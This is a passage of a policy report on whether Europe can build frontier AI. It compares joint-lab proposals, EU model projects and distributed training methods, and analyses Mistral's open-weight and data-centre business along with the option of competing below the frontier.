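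European executives make a more commercial case. *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the head of DeepL, a German translation company, as saying "We need our own models". It also quotes Mensch of Mistral, who warns that Europe would otherwise get "leftovers". Both men sell AI, so they would benefit from public support for it.

The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy, worries more about American offers than about threats. The Innovator's *Beware of Geeks Bearing Gifts* summarises its study of how American investments, partnerships and access deals can look attractive at first but slowly take away Europe's freedom to choose. The study divides frontier AI into 26 layers, from raw materials to talent and finance, and finds the EU strong in only a few, such as chipmaking machines, which ASML makes. "Sovereign" data centres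 that run on Nvidia's chips and software leave much of Europe's dependence on American technology in place.

That would be true of a European frontier lab too. It would still be an improvement in one respect, because chips already installed in Europe keep working if relations with Washington break down, while access to a model can end overnight. Chips rented abroad are less safe. The Future Society's *What compute on European soil might buy Europe* (2026) points to a bill, passed by the House of Representatives in January 2026, that would let the American government license remote access to American technology. The Future Society's director, Nick Moës, wants Europe to work with other affected countries and build a safety net of alliances and open models. He didn't include a joint lab among the measures he recommended to The Innovator.

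### Two plans for a joint lab

For nearly ten years, European AI researchers have been asking for a "CERN for AI", named after the physics laboratory that 12 European countries founded in 1954. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI*, published in early 2025, turned the idea into a detailed plan. Leicht's essay is much less detailed, but it takes the cost of reaching the frontier more seriously.

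| | CERN for AI | Leicht's project |
|---|---|---|
| Founding members | EU and EEA countries, UK, Switzerland, Canada | EU, Canada, Australia |
| Legal form | EU joint undertaking, like EuroHPC | company, at first owned mainly by governments |
| Control | board of national representatives, with two expert advisory boards | founders run it; each government appoints a "czar" as a go-between |
| Budget | €30–35 billion over three years | about $500 billion over four years |
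| Compute | roughly 900,000 H100-equivalents | roughly 7.5 million H100-equivalents |
| Frontier model | no date | about two years after launch |

(The compute figure for CERN for AI assumes that its €25 billion for data centres buys chips at Colossus 2's price. Leicht's is 3 million Blackwell chips at 2.5 H100-equivalents each.)

The two plans have different goals. CERN for AI would mainly study how to make general-purpose AI trustworthy, and should have the foundations to work at the frontier "one day". At least a quarter of its resources would go to basic research. Some programmes would run across universities and companies, while in-house teams would do the sensitive work and train the large models. Each programme director would have to defend a plan during a three-month trial. The institution would count as a success even if only about 10% of its programmes met their goals.

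The CERN for AI budget also dates from 2024. Spread evenly, €35 billion is about €12 billion a year, while OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026 alone. *AI Preparedness*, a later report from the same think tank, the Centre for Future Generations, lists CERN for AI as a long-term goal that depends on special zones where data centres get permits faster.

Leicht wants a company organised like OpenAI or Anthropic, because no other kind of organisation has built a frontier model. It would buy the useful parts of Mistral, Cohere (a Canadian lab that acquired Aleph Alpha in 2026) and others, without keeping their structures or brands. Britain, Japan and South Korea could join later, but he doubts they would join now, because each depends on the United States for security and Washington could offer it a better deal to stay out.

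| Item | Cost over four years |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Compensation for voters, industries and regions | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying existing companies | $25 billion |
| Rented compute until the data centres open | $25 billion |
| Electricity and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Access to foreign AI agents | $3 billion |
| Total | $486–511 billion |

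Leicht says his figures could be far off, but the largest one is plausible. It works out at $92,000 to $100,000 per Blackwell chip, 15% to 25% above the price implied by Colossus 2, and he expects an inexperienced buyer to pay extra. The $3 billion he allows for electricity itself is too low, because the finished data centres would draw 5 to 6 gigawatts, which would cost about €2.4 billion a year at American prices and two to three times that in Europe. His staff budget looks generous, with $40 billion for about 3,000 employees, or $3.3 million each per year, more than twice OpenAI's average stock award in 2025.

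The more serious problem is that the leading labs keep adding computing capacity. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. If its capacity triples in 2026, as its compute spending roughly has, it will end the year with about as much as Leicht's project would have after four years. The project would have fewer customers to serve and could use more of its chips for research, but $500 billion may still not be enough to stay at the frontier.

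### What Europe has started

No existing project is close to either plan. OpenEuroLLM, the EU-funded consortium, started in 2025 with a budget of about €37 million and some 20 partners. It has no large cluster of its own and depends on grants of time on EuroHPC's supercomputers, which it shares with scientists from every field. Its first model, Prelude 9B, came out in December 2026 (Inside IT, *Europa lanciert erstes KI-Sprachmodell*, 2026). It has 9 billion parameters, less than a fifth as many as Mistral Large 4 uses for each token.

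Germany's national project, SOOFI (Sovereign Open Source Foundation Models), received about €20 million from the economics ministry to build an open model with around 100 billion parameters. Its cluster of more than 1,000 rented Blackwell GPUs, in Deutsche Telekom's Munich data centre, is about a quarter the size of Mistral's training cluster.

The EU's Frontier AI Grand Challenge calls for a larger model, an open one with at least 400 billion parameters. It opened in February 2026 to companies that are based in the EU, under European control and experienced in building models with over 100 billion parameters, and they could bring academic partners. The single winner gets up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's total compute for a year (Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”*). In June the Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn. The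 consortium's model is to cover all 24 official EU languages (European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026)). Domyn's partner is Fraunhofer, the German research organisation, according to Petryszyn's *Unia Europejska chce mieć swój ChatGPT* (2026).

How much is 2.5%? Suppose that EuroHPC's machines add up to 40,000 H100-equivalents, of which JUPITER in Germany supplies more than half. The winner's share is then 1,000, and a year at 35% utilisation gives

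1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × (3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is near the low end of the range for Mistral Large 4, but it has to cover experiments as well as the final run. If EUROPA divides its compute as Z.ai or MiniMax did, only 1.4 to 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP will be left for the final run, less than DeepSeek used for V3 in 2024. Unless the partners add a lot of their own compute, the model will probably match frontier models in size but not in ability.

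The newest project is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched it with the Commission, and it combines public compute with private investment in a new research lab, according to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). The lab will be non-profit. Private partners have promised €800 million over five years (Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026)). The lab should start work in the second quarter of 2027 (Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*).

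Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026) gives the EFAI initiative's compute as 100 million GPU-hours a year, equivalent to about 11,400 GPUs running non-stop. If they are as fast as H100s, EFAI will have slightly more compute than the cluster behind Mistral Large 4, and about 1/150 of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

Europe is willing to spend more on AI when the money goes to industry. *Europe's billion-euro offensive* (Krempl, 2026) reports that 19 EU countries are backing an industrial AI programme worth more than €10 billion.

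### One lab, one winner or many partners

These projects rest on different ideas of how to build good models. Leicht assumes that current methods work and that Europe lacks scale, so he would put nearly all resources into one organisation. His plan fits the record best, since every frontier model so far has come from a single company with its own team and a huge stock of chips. But if the founders choose badly, there would be no second team to fall back on.

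A competition is one way to hedge against that. In the strongest version, a government funds several teams, compares their results and gives more compute to the best after each round. The Grand Challenge picked a single winner before training began, so it could compare the teams' track records and proposals but not the models they would build with the prize. It also treats a frontier model as a one-off project. A lab that gets a year of compute has little reason to hire people for the next model, and most of what it learns may be lost when its staff leave.

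OpenEuroLLM shares the work and compute among many institutions. This is a good way to collect text in small languages and train researchers in several countries, but it suits frontier training less well, because decisions about data, design and reinforcement learning depend on one another and have to be made quickly.

EFAI has one lab, which will look for new kinds of AI, such as models of the physical world, instead of trying to compete using current methods. Leicht calls such bets long shots, since a better-equipped lab would probably make any breakthrough first or copy it. Past breakthroughs support his view. But for a lab with €1 billion, a long shot is more sensible than a small imitation of OpenAI, as long as nobody relies on the lab for secure access to frontier models in the next few years.

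Some people would rather build on existing institutions. Kimmo Koski, head of the Finnish computing centre CSC, said the EU should make better use of EuroHPC "instead of reinventing the wheel" (Research Professional News, *Cern for AI seen as a positive step*, 2025). Hoos and Irgens, in *The European Commission is playing with words*, reply that the original CERN succeeded because its founders gave it autonomy, and that the Commission's initiatives offer far less. EuroHPC is good at sharing computers among thousands of users, but a frontier lab needs computing power concentrated among very few.

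### Training one model in several places

Distributed training could make a joint lab easier to build, because the lab wouldn't need one enormous site. Spreading training across sites is difficult because of how it works inside one data centre. In a method called data parallelism, groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and process different batches of text. After every step, they average the parameter changes that each group has computed, so that all the copies stay identical.

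The averaging moves a lot of data, about 20 gigabytes per step for a model with 10 billion parameters, and the step can't finish until the slowest link has delivered its share (Chugh, in *DiLoCo*). When a model is too big for one chip, engineers also split its layers across several chips, which must exchange results many times within each step (Hugging Face slides, 2025). Those chips must stay close together, but copies of the whole model can be far apart if they communicate less often.

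In 2023 Google DeepMind researchers published a method for this called DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication". It works as follows:

1. Every data centre starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each one trains its copy on its own share of the text for about 500 steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each one then calculates how far its parameters have moved from the starting point.
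4. The data centres average these movements and apply the result to the shared copy, also carrying over some of the direction from earlier rounds.
5. All of them continue from the new shared copy.

They now exchange data once in 500 steps, so traffic between them falls by a factor of about 500.

Training copies of a model at distant sites has two drawbacks. Chips may sit idle while the sites exchange updates, and the copies drift apart between exchanges, so the averaged model may learn less from the same text. Prime Intellect, an American start-up, kept its chips busy 90% to 95% of the time while training a model across two continents, but that figure measures only the first drawback. The company's paper, *OpenDiLoCo*, warns that the method works in specific situations and isn't always a replacement for ordinary training.

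Later results are better. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) found that DiLoCo improves relative to ordinary training as models get larger. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes a version in which data centres don't have to wait for one another, so one can fail and rejoin later. Models trained this way averaged 64.1% on a set of benchmarks, against 64.4% with the ordinary method. In simulations with eight data centres, this version needed 0.84 gigabits per second between sites instead of 198.

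Google used it to train a model with 12 billion parameters across four American regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. The model had about 1% of Mistral Large 4's total parameters. OpenAI and Google have trained much larger models, including GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5, across several data centres, but they haven't published how far apart the sites were (*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025)), and they may have used much faster private links. Training across sites is therefore routine at the frontier, but there is less evidence that it works over the kind of connection that European supercomputers could share cheaply.

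### Pooling three clusters, and then seven

Ciccone (2025) describes a European plan to train a model with 14 billion parameters on 11 trillion tokens, using public supercomputers at more than three institutions. Training on the first 2.5 trillion tokens took 21 days on about 400 GPUs of MareNostrum 5, in Barcelona, at 1.4 million tokens per second. At that speed, the other 8.5 trillion would take 70 days. Three such clusters could finish them in 23 days if no time were lost.

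They do lose some. At 2 bytes per parameter, each exchange sends 28 gigabytes, which takes about 45 seconds at 5 gigabits per second. Suppose that a training step takes 3 seconds and that the clusters exchange data every H steps. The share of time they spend training is

3H / (3H + 45)

| Steps between exchanges | Time spent training | Days needed for 8.5 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary training) | 6% | 375 |
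| 100 | 87% | 27 |
| 500 | 97% | 24 |

With ordinary training, three pooled clusters would be five times slower than one cluster alone. With 100 steps between exchanges, the interval Ciccone's team planned to test, they would finish in well under half the time. The team also planned to compress the exchanged numbers to 8 or 4 bits, which would cut the wait further. The table does not account for the possibility that the model learns less from each token.

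Frontier models are harder to train across several sites. A mixture-of-experts model uses few of its parameters for each token, but the sites have to synchronise all of them. For a model with 1 trillion parameters, each exchange transfers 2 terabytes, which takes 53 minutes at 5 gigabits per second and less than 3 minutes at 100 gigabits per second. Fast fibre between the sites therefore matters, and Andersson Lipcsey and Negele recommend that the EU survey its cross-border connections.

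Pooling all seven planned gigafactories at their full minimum size would give 600,000 H100-equivalents. With 10% lost to distance, a 90-day run would come to

600,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × (7.8 × 10⁶) × 0.9 ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP

That is probably comparable to the largest runs of 2026. But the gigafactories won't reach full size before 2028, and if the largest runs grow fivefold a year, they would be 25 times bigger by then. The operators would also have to turn away all other customers for three months.

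Andersson Lipcsey and Negele conclude that distributed training eases two of Europe's three bottlenecks, power and politics, but doesn't add to the supply of chips, the third. Smaller sites get grid connections more easily and can free up grid capacity by adjusting their demand. More countries can host part of the project, which makes it easier to agree on. Europe could also combine its existing chips to train a single model, which most of its clusters are too small to do alone. Distributed training doesn't address the lack of European capital, which the two researchers name as the chief cause of the overall gap with American labs.

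Shared training also raises legal questions. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk and gives its developer extra duties. If five institutions in five countries train such a model together, they have to settle who has those duties and who is liable for mistakes. AI World's *EU AI development as a federated design problem* (2026) considers these questions harder than the technology.

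### Objections and the advocates' replies

The most obvious objection is the cost. Leicht replies that Germany alone has taken on special debt packages of a similar size, and that governments would own shares in a lab that could become very valuable. His figure of $125 billion a year is around 0.6% of the EU's annual output, so the coalition could afford it. But governments have borrowed on this scale for emergencies that voters could already see, such as Covid and the loss of Russian gas. Leicht himself expects "none of this will happen" unless politics changes a great deal.

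Even a willing coalition might be too slow. On 30 November 2026, Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026) reported an EU envoy's estimate that Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up, and the gigafactory programme has already taken longer than that to get from announcement to bids. Advocates point out that Germany built liquefied gas terminals within ten months in 2022 and that EuroHPC was operating ten months after the Commission proposed it. But EuroHPC then struggled to recruit and had only 36 staff in 2023, which the Centre for Future Generations itself cites as a reason to give a new lab freedom over hiring and pay.

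Governments that pay for a project usually want some of the work done at home. To address this, the think tank would spread the less sensitive programmes across Europe, limit national representatives to high-level strategy and leave daily decisions to the director. It cites the European Space Agency as a model for that division of powers. The agency is also the best-known example of governments' demand for work at home, since it awards contracts to each country's industry roughly in proportion to what the country pays. Leicht would have members commit most of their money irrevocably, which protects the project if some withdraw but makes joining a harder decision.

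A new lab would also lack an experienced team. Leicht would hire about seven founders and 150 senior researchers from the American labs, offering each founder a package worth hundreds of millions of dollars. He would set aside $10 billion to replace the shares that recruits give up by leaving. He thinks speed matters here as well, because the labs are limiting what each employee knows. The new team would need AI agents too, and Anthropic already restricts the use of its best models for developing rival ones.

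Washington could stop the project before it trained anything by blocking sales of Nvidia chips to a lab whose stated purpose is to match American models. Leicht replies that the coalition could threaten to withhold ASML's machines and other supplies, which would give Nvidia a strong reason to lobby on Europe's side. He admits that this is very risky. It would also exhaust the leverage that Europe might otherwise use to get access to American models.

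Finally, the lab would need customers. Leicht would start with governments and companies that handle secrets, and then protect the lab from American competition in Europe if necessary. He accepts that this protection would hurt European firms if the lab's model were worse than those available elsewhere. CERN for AI would license its models to companies and rent out spare compute, which is cheaper but brings in less money and less feedback from users. Either lab would need a large income soon, because AI chips last about four years on average. If Leicht's $500 billion ran out before revenue arrived, governments would have to pay for a second set of chips.

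## Selling open-weight models and controlled infrastructure

Mistral hopes to fund better models by selling to customers who want control over their AI. This has become a real business, but it is far too small to pay for frontier training. If Mistral builds the gigawatt of computing capacity it plans for 2030 and rents most of it out at a reasonable profit, it might keep about 200,000 H100-equivalents for itself. That is 21 times the size of the cluster that trained Mistral Large 4, and about a ninth of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

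### What the customers are buying

A bank that sends its clients' files to an American model has to trust the provider with the data, and it loses the tool if the provider or the US government cuts off access. If it downloads an open-weight model, it can run the model on its own machines, adapt it and keep using it whatever happens to the developer. Mistral says in *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* that most of its customers already run its models in their own data centres or cloud accounts. The company argues that organisations used to ask who had the most powerful model, and now ask how to use AI without giving up control of it. Dastin writes in *Microsoft to fund Mistral's European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal* that Washington made that question more urgent in Europe when it suspended two Anthropic models in June.

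On this view, Mistral's models only have to be good enough for the job. BNP Paribas, Mistral's first customer, runs them on its own premises because of its security rules. VentureBeat (2026) reports the bank's claim that AI agents cut the share of incomplete files in its customer identity checks from 80% to 10%. The bank made this claim in a video shown at Mistral's conference and didn't say how a stronger model would have done. Still, it is decent evidence that a large bank can get useful work from a model behind the frontier. But the argument weakens as the gap with the frontier widens, because customers then give up more capability in exchange for control.

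Mistral adopted this strategy partly because it had lost its lead in open models. Sacra's *$400M/year Napoleon of sovereign AI* dates that loss to the winter of 2024–25, when DeepSeek released cheaper and better models. Mistral then turned to selling private installations, tools and technical help.

### Where the money comes from

Anyone can download the weights, so Mistral charges for products and services such as hosted access, software for building AI agents, and engineers who adapt the models to a customer's work. Its Forge service trains custom models on a company's own data, which changes the model's parameters. The cheaper alternative is to let a standard model look up company documents as it answers. Early users of Forge include Ericsson, ASML and the European Space Agency.

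Mistral also bought Emmi AI in May 2026. Emmi's models learn from the results of physics simulations and can then predict in seconds what a conventional simulation takes hours to calculate. Engineers still need conventional simulations for final checks and unusual cases, but they can try many more designs first. BMW is working with Mistral on models for crash simulation, and Airbus on uses ranging from aircraft design to on-board systems, according to Mistral's *AI Now Summit 2026* (2026). Mistral also supplies the French military, RTÉ reports.

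In February 2026 Mensch put Mistral's annualised revenue at over $400 million, up from $20 million a year earlier. PYMNTS's *Mistral Pushes EU AI Freedom as Revenues Top $400 Million* explains that this figure is the previous month's sales multiplied by 12. About 60% of revenue comes from Europe, according to The Decoder. Mistral doesn't seem to have published separate revenue figures for models, custom work and computing capacity, which would test the strategy better than the total does.

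Mistral's revenue target for 2026 is also unclear. The Decoder describes it as $1 billion of annualised revenue by the end of the year, and VentureBeat as €1 billion of revenue in 2026. If monthly sales grew steadily from $33 million in January to $83 million in December, Mistral would hit the first target, but its revenue for the year would be only about $660 million. Even €1 billion equals about six days of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter.

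### The data centres

Until recently Mistral relied on cloud companies for the computing power to serve its models. In March 2026 it borrowed $830 million from seven banks to buy 13,800 Nvidia GB300 chips for a data centre at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris. These chips have about as much computing power as 34,500 H100s, 3.6 times as much as the Large 4 cluster, which may be part of the same order. OpenAI had about 50 times as much computing power as the 13,800 chips at the end of 2025.

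| Site | Computing power | Opening |
|---|---|---|
| Bruyères-le-Châtel, France | 44 MW | early 2026 |
| Les Ulis, France | 10 MW | planned for third quarter of 2026 |
| Borlänge, Sweden | 23 MW at first | 2027 |
| Fouju, France | 96 MW, rising to 200 MW | early 2028 |

Mistral aims to reach 200 megawatts by the end of 2027 and up to 1 gigawatt by 2030. The three sites due by the end of 2027 total only 77 megawatts, so the first target looks hard to meet. Borlänge may grow quickly, since heise's *European AI Autonomy* gives its budget as €1.2 billion, about twice what 23 megawatts should cost at American prices. But even with Fouju at its full 200 megawatts, these sites would supply little more than a quarter of the gigawatt.

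Fouju has better prospects of getting electricity than most European sites. The French grid operator is due to deliver 240 megawatts there by the end of 2027 and 700 megawatts before the end of 2029, according to La Clé Publique's *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (2026). The campus belongs to a joint venture of Mistral, Nvidia, the French public investment bank Bpifrance and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX, so Mistral doesn't control it alone. Gulf Today (2026) reports that the venture wants to develop up to 3 gigawatts across France, which could supply the rest of Mistral's gigawatt if the partners find the money.

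### Selling capacity before it exists

With its August 2026 plan, Mistral is trying to secure the long contracts that lenders want to see before construction starts. Companies commit money now in exchange for "European Compute Units", which they can spend on Mistral's computing services once the capacity is ready. The commitments last about five years and buyers can't leave early, according to Stanciuc's *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet* (2026). Buyers also accept the risk that Mistral builds late.

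The first five buyers are ASML, the travel-technology company Amadeus, the consultancy Capgemini, the shipping group CMA CGM and Caisse des Dépôts, a French state financial institution. As Stanciuc notes, ASML led Mistral's 2025 funding round, so its order is weaker evidence of demand than one from an unconnected company. French industrial policy may also partly explain the order from Caisse des Dépôts. But five-year commitments are much firmer than the letters of intent that the EU accepts from gigafactory bidders.

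Microsoft is probably a bigger customer than any of them. In July it agreed to spend billions of dollars on Mistral's European capacity. Mistral will install thousands of Nvidia's newest Vera Rubin chips to supply it. Microsoft and Mistral (2026) say the deal will help Microsoft meet growing demand for its own cloud and AI services. The companies haven't disclosed the exact terms, but even $2 billion spread over five years would bring in $400 million a year, as much as Mistral's annualised revenue in February.

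### What €3 billion buys

Samsung Electronics led Mistral's September round, which raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion. According to Stanciuc's *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (2026), one co-lead was the Scaleup Europe Fund, which has about €5 billion and was set up by the European Commission so that large technology companies wouldn't have to raise money abroad. FW.MEDIA's *Avec 3 milliards d’euros, MISTRAL change de métier* (2026) notes that Mistral hasn't said whether the round included sales of existing shares. If it did, Mistral received less than €3 billion.

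The March loan gives a price for the chips. Laurent (2026), in *Mistral réunit 722 millions d’euros pour financer l’achat de 13 800 GPU*, converts it to €722 million, or about €52,300 per chip. At that price the whole round would buy

€3 billion / €52,300 ≈ 57,000 chips ≈ 143,000 H100-equivalents

The figure falls to about 110,000 if buildings and power equipment are included, as they are in the price of Colossus 2. Mistral also has to pay for research, staff and expansion abroad. The round equals about five weeks of Anthropic's compute spending, or 25 days of OpenAI's.

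The September round would also cover only about a tenth of the planned gigawatt. In a 2025 question in the Assemblée nationale, a French deputy put the cost of a 1.4-gigawatt campus at Fouju at €30–50 billion, or €21–36 billion per gigawatt. Colossus 2's price implies about €28 billion per gigawatt. At best, Mistral's €4 billion investment programme can pay for the first 200 megawatts. The company doesn't need to raise the rest by selling shares, since banks have already lent it money for chips. If lenders put in €2 for every €1 of the September round, the total of €9 billion would pay for about 320 megawatts.

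### Can customers pay for better models?

The strategy depends on a feedback loop. Customers pay for infrastructure and services, and Mistral spends the income on training. It also uses what it learns from its customers' work to improve the next model, which attracts more customers.

The financial half is easy to test with a simple model. Suppose that Mistral builds 1 gigawatt, rents out part of it at a markup m over cost, and uses the rest itself. If the rent has to cover the cost of the whole gigawatt, the share that Mistral can keep is

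m / (1 + m)

At about a million H100-equivalents per gigawatt, this gives:

| Markup over cost | Share Mistral keeps | H100-equivalents | Compared with OpenAI, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 91,000 | 5% |
| 25% | 20% | 200,000 | 11% |
| 50% | 33% | 333,000 | 19% |
| 100% | 50% | 500,000 | 29% |

These figures assume that Mistral finds a customer for every chip it wants to rent out. Newer chips will do more work per megawatt, but the American labs will have them too, and by 2030 OpenAI will probably have many times its 2025 capacity. Renting out chips could therefore give Mistral enough compute to stay a serious developer, perhaps on the level of today's Chinese labs, but it can't close the gap by itself. Closing it would require much more income from Mistral's models and software, or investors willing to pay for chips that earn nothing at first.

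Learning from customers' use, the other half of the loop, conflicts with Mistral's main selling point, its promise that customers can build on its technology without exposing their data or ways of working to outsiders. If a bank runs a Mistral model behind its own firewall, Mistral doesn't automatically see where the model fails, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic can see failures in models on their own servers. Mistral can still learn from its hosted services and from engineers who work alongside customers, and it may learn things from a few hard problems at Airbus or ASML that it wouldn't learn from millions of ordinary chats. But some of those lessons will end up in private models that Mistral can't use elsewhere.

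Mensch is more optimistic. On 8 October, two days after the preview of Large 4 opened, he told French radio that Mistral was only a few months from catching up with the American giants (Journal du Net, *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA*, 2026). He pointed to the much larger amount of compute behind the new model. More compute should help, but Large 4 is still well behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, which trails the leaders.

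### Is Mistral becoming a cloud company?

FW.MEDIA argues that Mistral has changed from a research lab into an infrastructure company. A research lab hires scientists and buys computing time, while an infrastructure company also has to find land, secure electricity, keep thousands of chips running and replace them before they become outdated. The change brings Mistral new costs and new competitors. In June, Le Monde Informatique's *Mistral a-t-il déjà perdu ou compris où se repositionner ?* called the company clearly outdistanced in language models and suggested that it might find its market elsewhere.

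Mensch argues that AI and the cloud are now the same business. According to French Tech Journal, he told a French parliamentary committee that to rebuild a cloud industry, Europe has to win high-margin AI services first and "work down toward low-level services", rather than compete on low-margin basic services. Lacroix, now Mistral's chief technology officer, adds that computing power is scarce and that owning data centres secures it for both Mistral and its customers.

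This is a good answer as long as customers want Mistral's models. If they mainly want its chips, the margins will be low and the company could end up like SpaceXAI, mainly renting chips to stronger labs. Mistral has a better reason to take that risk than SpaceXAI did, because it has never had enough chips.

### Chinese models on European servers

In August Mistral began offering GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own platform, and plans to add more open models from other developers. Selling a Chinese model is awkward for a company that promises European independence. Mistral replies that different jobs need different models and customers can now choose among them without changing where their data goes.

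The reply is reasonable on data protection, but it shows that customers can get control without using a Mistral model. A European company that can run Kimi or GLM on European servers gets a stronger model and keeps most of the protections. Mistral then has to compete on its support for European languages, its engineers, and the trust of customers who don't want to use Chinese models for sensitive work. Hosting other developers' models protects Mistral's infrastructure income if its own models fall further behind, but that income then depends less on demand for Mistral's models.

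### American chips, investors and customers

Mistral's compute depends on American companies, although Mensch said in February that Mistral offered "models, software and compute that is fully independent from U.S. players". The chips at Bruyères-le-Châtel come from Nvidia, as will those for the Microsoft deal, and Nvidia and Microsoft both own shares in Mistral. Futurum Group's *Mistral AI Shifts to Full-Stack Strategy With Vibe and Industrial AI* (2026) mentions a CNBC report that Mistral is exploring custom chips, but designing one takes years and Mistral would still need a foreign factory to make it.

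Mistral and Microsoft defend their deal as a way to combine American and European technology. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told Reuters that it would provide "continuous and assured access". La Clé Publique argues more convincingly that sovereignty means having enough capacity and alternatives to choose, and that Europe is less dependent when it imports chips than when it also rents nearly all its computing from American companies.

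Microsoft's role as a customer is more worrying, because every chip it uses is unavailable to European companies, and Mistral may come to depend on its orders. But without a customer of that size, Mistral might not get the money to build the capacity.

### Rivals can sell the same model

Open weights also make it hard for Mistral to charge much for access to its models. Where the licence allows, another cloud company can download a Mistral model, run it more cheaply and keep the revenue without having paid for the training. Mensch told Fortune (2025) that Mistral shares its weights and many of its findings but keeps some trade secrets, because they are part of the value it brings to customers. A rival host that copies the model still lacks the team that adapts it to an aircraft factory, so Mistral's custom work is better protected than its ordinary paid access. But custom work is harder to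 expand because each project needs skilled people.

Rivals with closed models may be the greater threat. Google sells an appliance that runs its Gemini models at the customer's own site, and Sacra considers it direct competition for Mistral's on-premises business in Europe. Customers who mainly want to keep their data on site can do so with Google and get a much stronger model. But they still can't inspect or freely modify Gemini, and they depend on an American company for updates. Mistral's advantage is therefore strongest with customers who worry about losing access as well as privacy, such as armed forces, governments and some banks.

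## Competing below the frontier

Europe could also leave frontier models to others and concentrate on putting AI to use. Its companies would build small models for particular jobs, or applications that run on somebody else's large model. The case for this is strong for jobs where performance can only improve so far, such as checking documents or reading X-rays, because last year's model may already be good enough. It is weaker for programming, research and cybersecurity, where better models keep making new work possible.

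### Bruegel's argument

*Catch-up with the US or prosper below the tech frontier?* (2024), a policy brief by Bertin Martens for the Brussels think tank Bruegel, makes the economic case for competing below the frontier. Meta's most advanced computing centre reportedly had 600,000 Nvidia chips. Martens calculates that at $30,000 each, the chips alone would cost $18 billion, more than twice EuroHPC's seven-year budget. Equipping all nine EuroHPC supercomputers on that scale and replacing the chips every year would cost $162 billion a year.

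That last figure is far too high, because AI chips last about four years, not one, and Europe wouldn't need nine such centres. The chips for a single centre would have cost about $4.5 billion a year, which European governments could have paid. But OpenAI's compute budget for 2026 is about eleven times that, which supports Martens's conclusion despite the errors in his calculation.

His point about customers is stronger. Microsoft can put a new model into its office software, Google into search and Meta into advertising, so each has a way to earn back the cost of training. Europe has no technology company with outlets like these and is also short of large cloud providers and venture capital. A public computing cluster provides none of these, so a European start-up that trained a good model on one would probably still need an American partner to sell it.

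Martens also estimates how large a market has to be to repay the investment. Suppose that AI makes the 90% of the economy outside the digital sector 3% more productive, and that digital companies collect half of the gain. The yearly investment they can recover is

GDP × 0.9 × 0.03 × 0.5 = 0.0135 × GDP

Investing €1 trillion a year would require a market with a GDP of about €74 trillion (Martens gives €72 trillion), roughly that of all the advanced economies together. The EU's GDP of about €18 trillion would support around €240 billion a year, twice the yearly cost of Leicht's $500 billion project. By this formula, the European market is big enough for a frontier lab, but the lab would have to win nearly half of the EU's AI revenue from American competitors with better models.

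Martens expects most productivity growth to come from models behind the frontier, because companies take years to reorganise their work around a new technology. Bruegel's *Europe's artificial intelligence strategy should be built on European strengths* (2026) adds that no lead lasts, because rivals copy it too quickly. Rivals do copy quickly, but the leaders stay ahead by releasing better models in the meantime.

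### Specialised models and industrial data

Draghi's 2024 report on competitiveness, as Bruegel summarises it, proposed public and private investment in both general models and models for particular industries, along with large shared pools of training data and €100 billion for AI infrastructure. The industry models would bring AI into sectors such as manufacturing, chemicals and robotics, where Europe already has strong companies. Martens thinks these specialised models need no subsidy, because developers were already releasing more than a dozen of them an hour in 2024. Stasenko and Langlais reject the whole approach as "a comfortable lie". They argue that Europe would stop getting practice at building models.

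Specialised models need very little compute. Adapting a model with 10 billion parameters to 100 million tokens of a company's own text takes

6 × 10¹⁰ × 10⁸ = 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

or about five hours of H100 time at 35% utilisation. The scarce input is the data. Anyone can collect text from the web, but the vibrations of a failing gearbox or the movements of a robot fitting a car door are recorded only in factories, and Europe has a lot of those. European factories installed about 85,000 industrial robots in 2024, against 34,000 in the United States, according to the International Federation of Robotics. China installed 295,000, so any advantage from industrial data is one over America only. The data also belong to thousands of companies that store them in different formats and are reluctant to share.

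Calcara (2026), of a Brussels research centre on security and diplomacy, would start with healthcare, where Europe has universal health systems and large sets of patient records. One of the best-measured European results comes from a Swedish randomised trial with more than 100,000 women. Radiologists who used breast-screening software from the Dutch company ScreenPoint found 29% more cancers, with 44% fewer readings, than those who worked without it. The software does one job, and ScreenPoint didn't need a frontier language model to build it.

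The evidence for most other European successes is limited to commercial figures or companies' own claims, such as BNP Paribas's account of its customer checks. Lovable, a Swedish company whose software builds websites and apps from written descriptions, reached $100 million in annualised revenue eight months after launch. It shows how fast an application can grow while depending on other companies' language models.

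### What a lag of several months costs

Lagging behind the frontier affects only companies that use a European or open-weight model instead of renting the newest Claude or GPT model. Economists disagree about how much it costs them.

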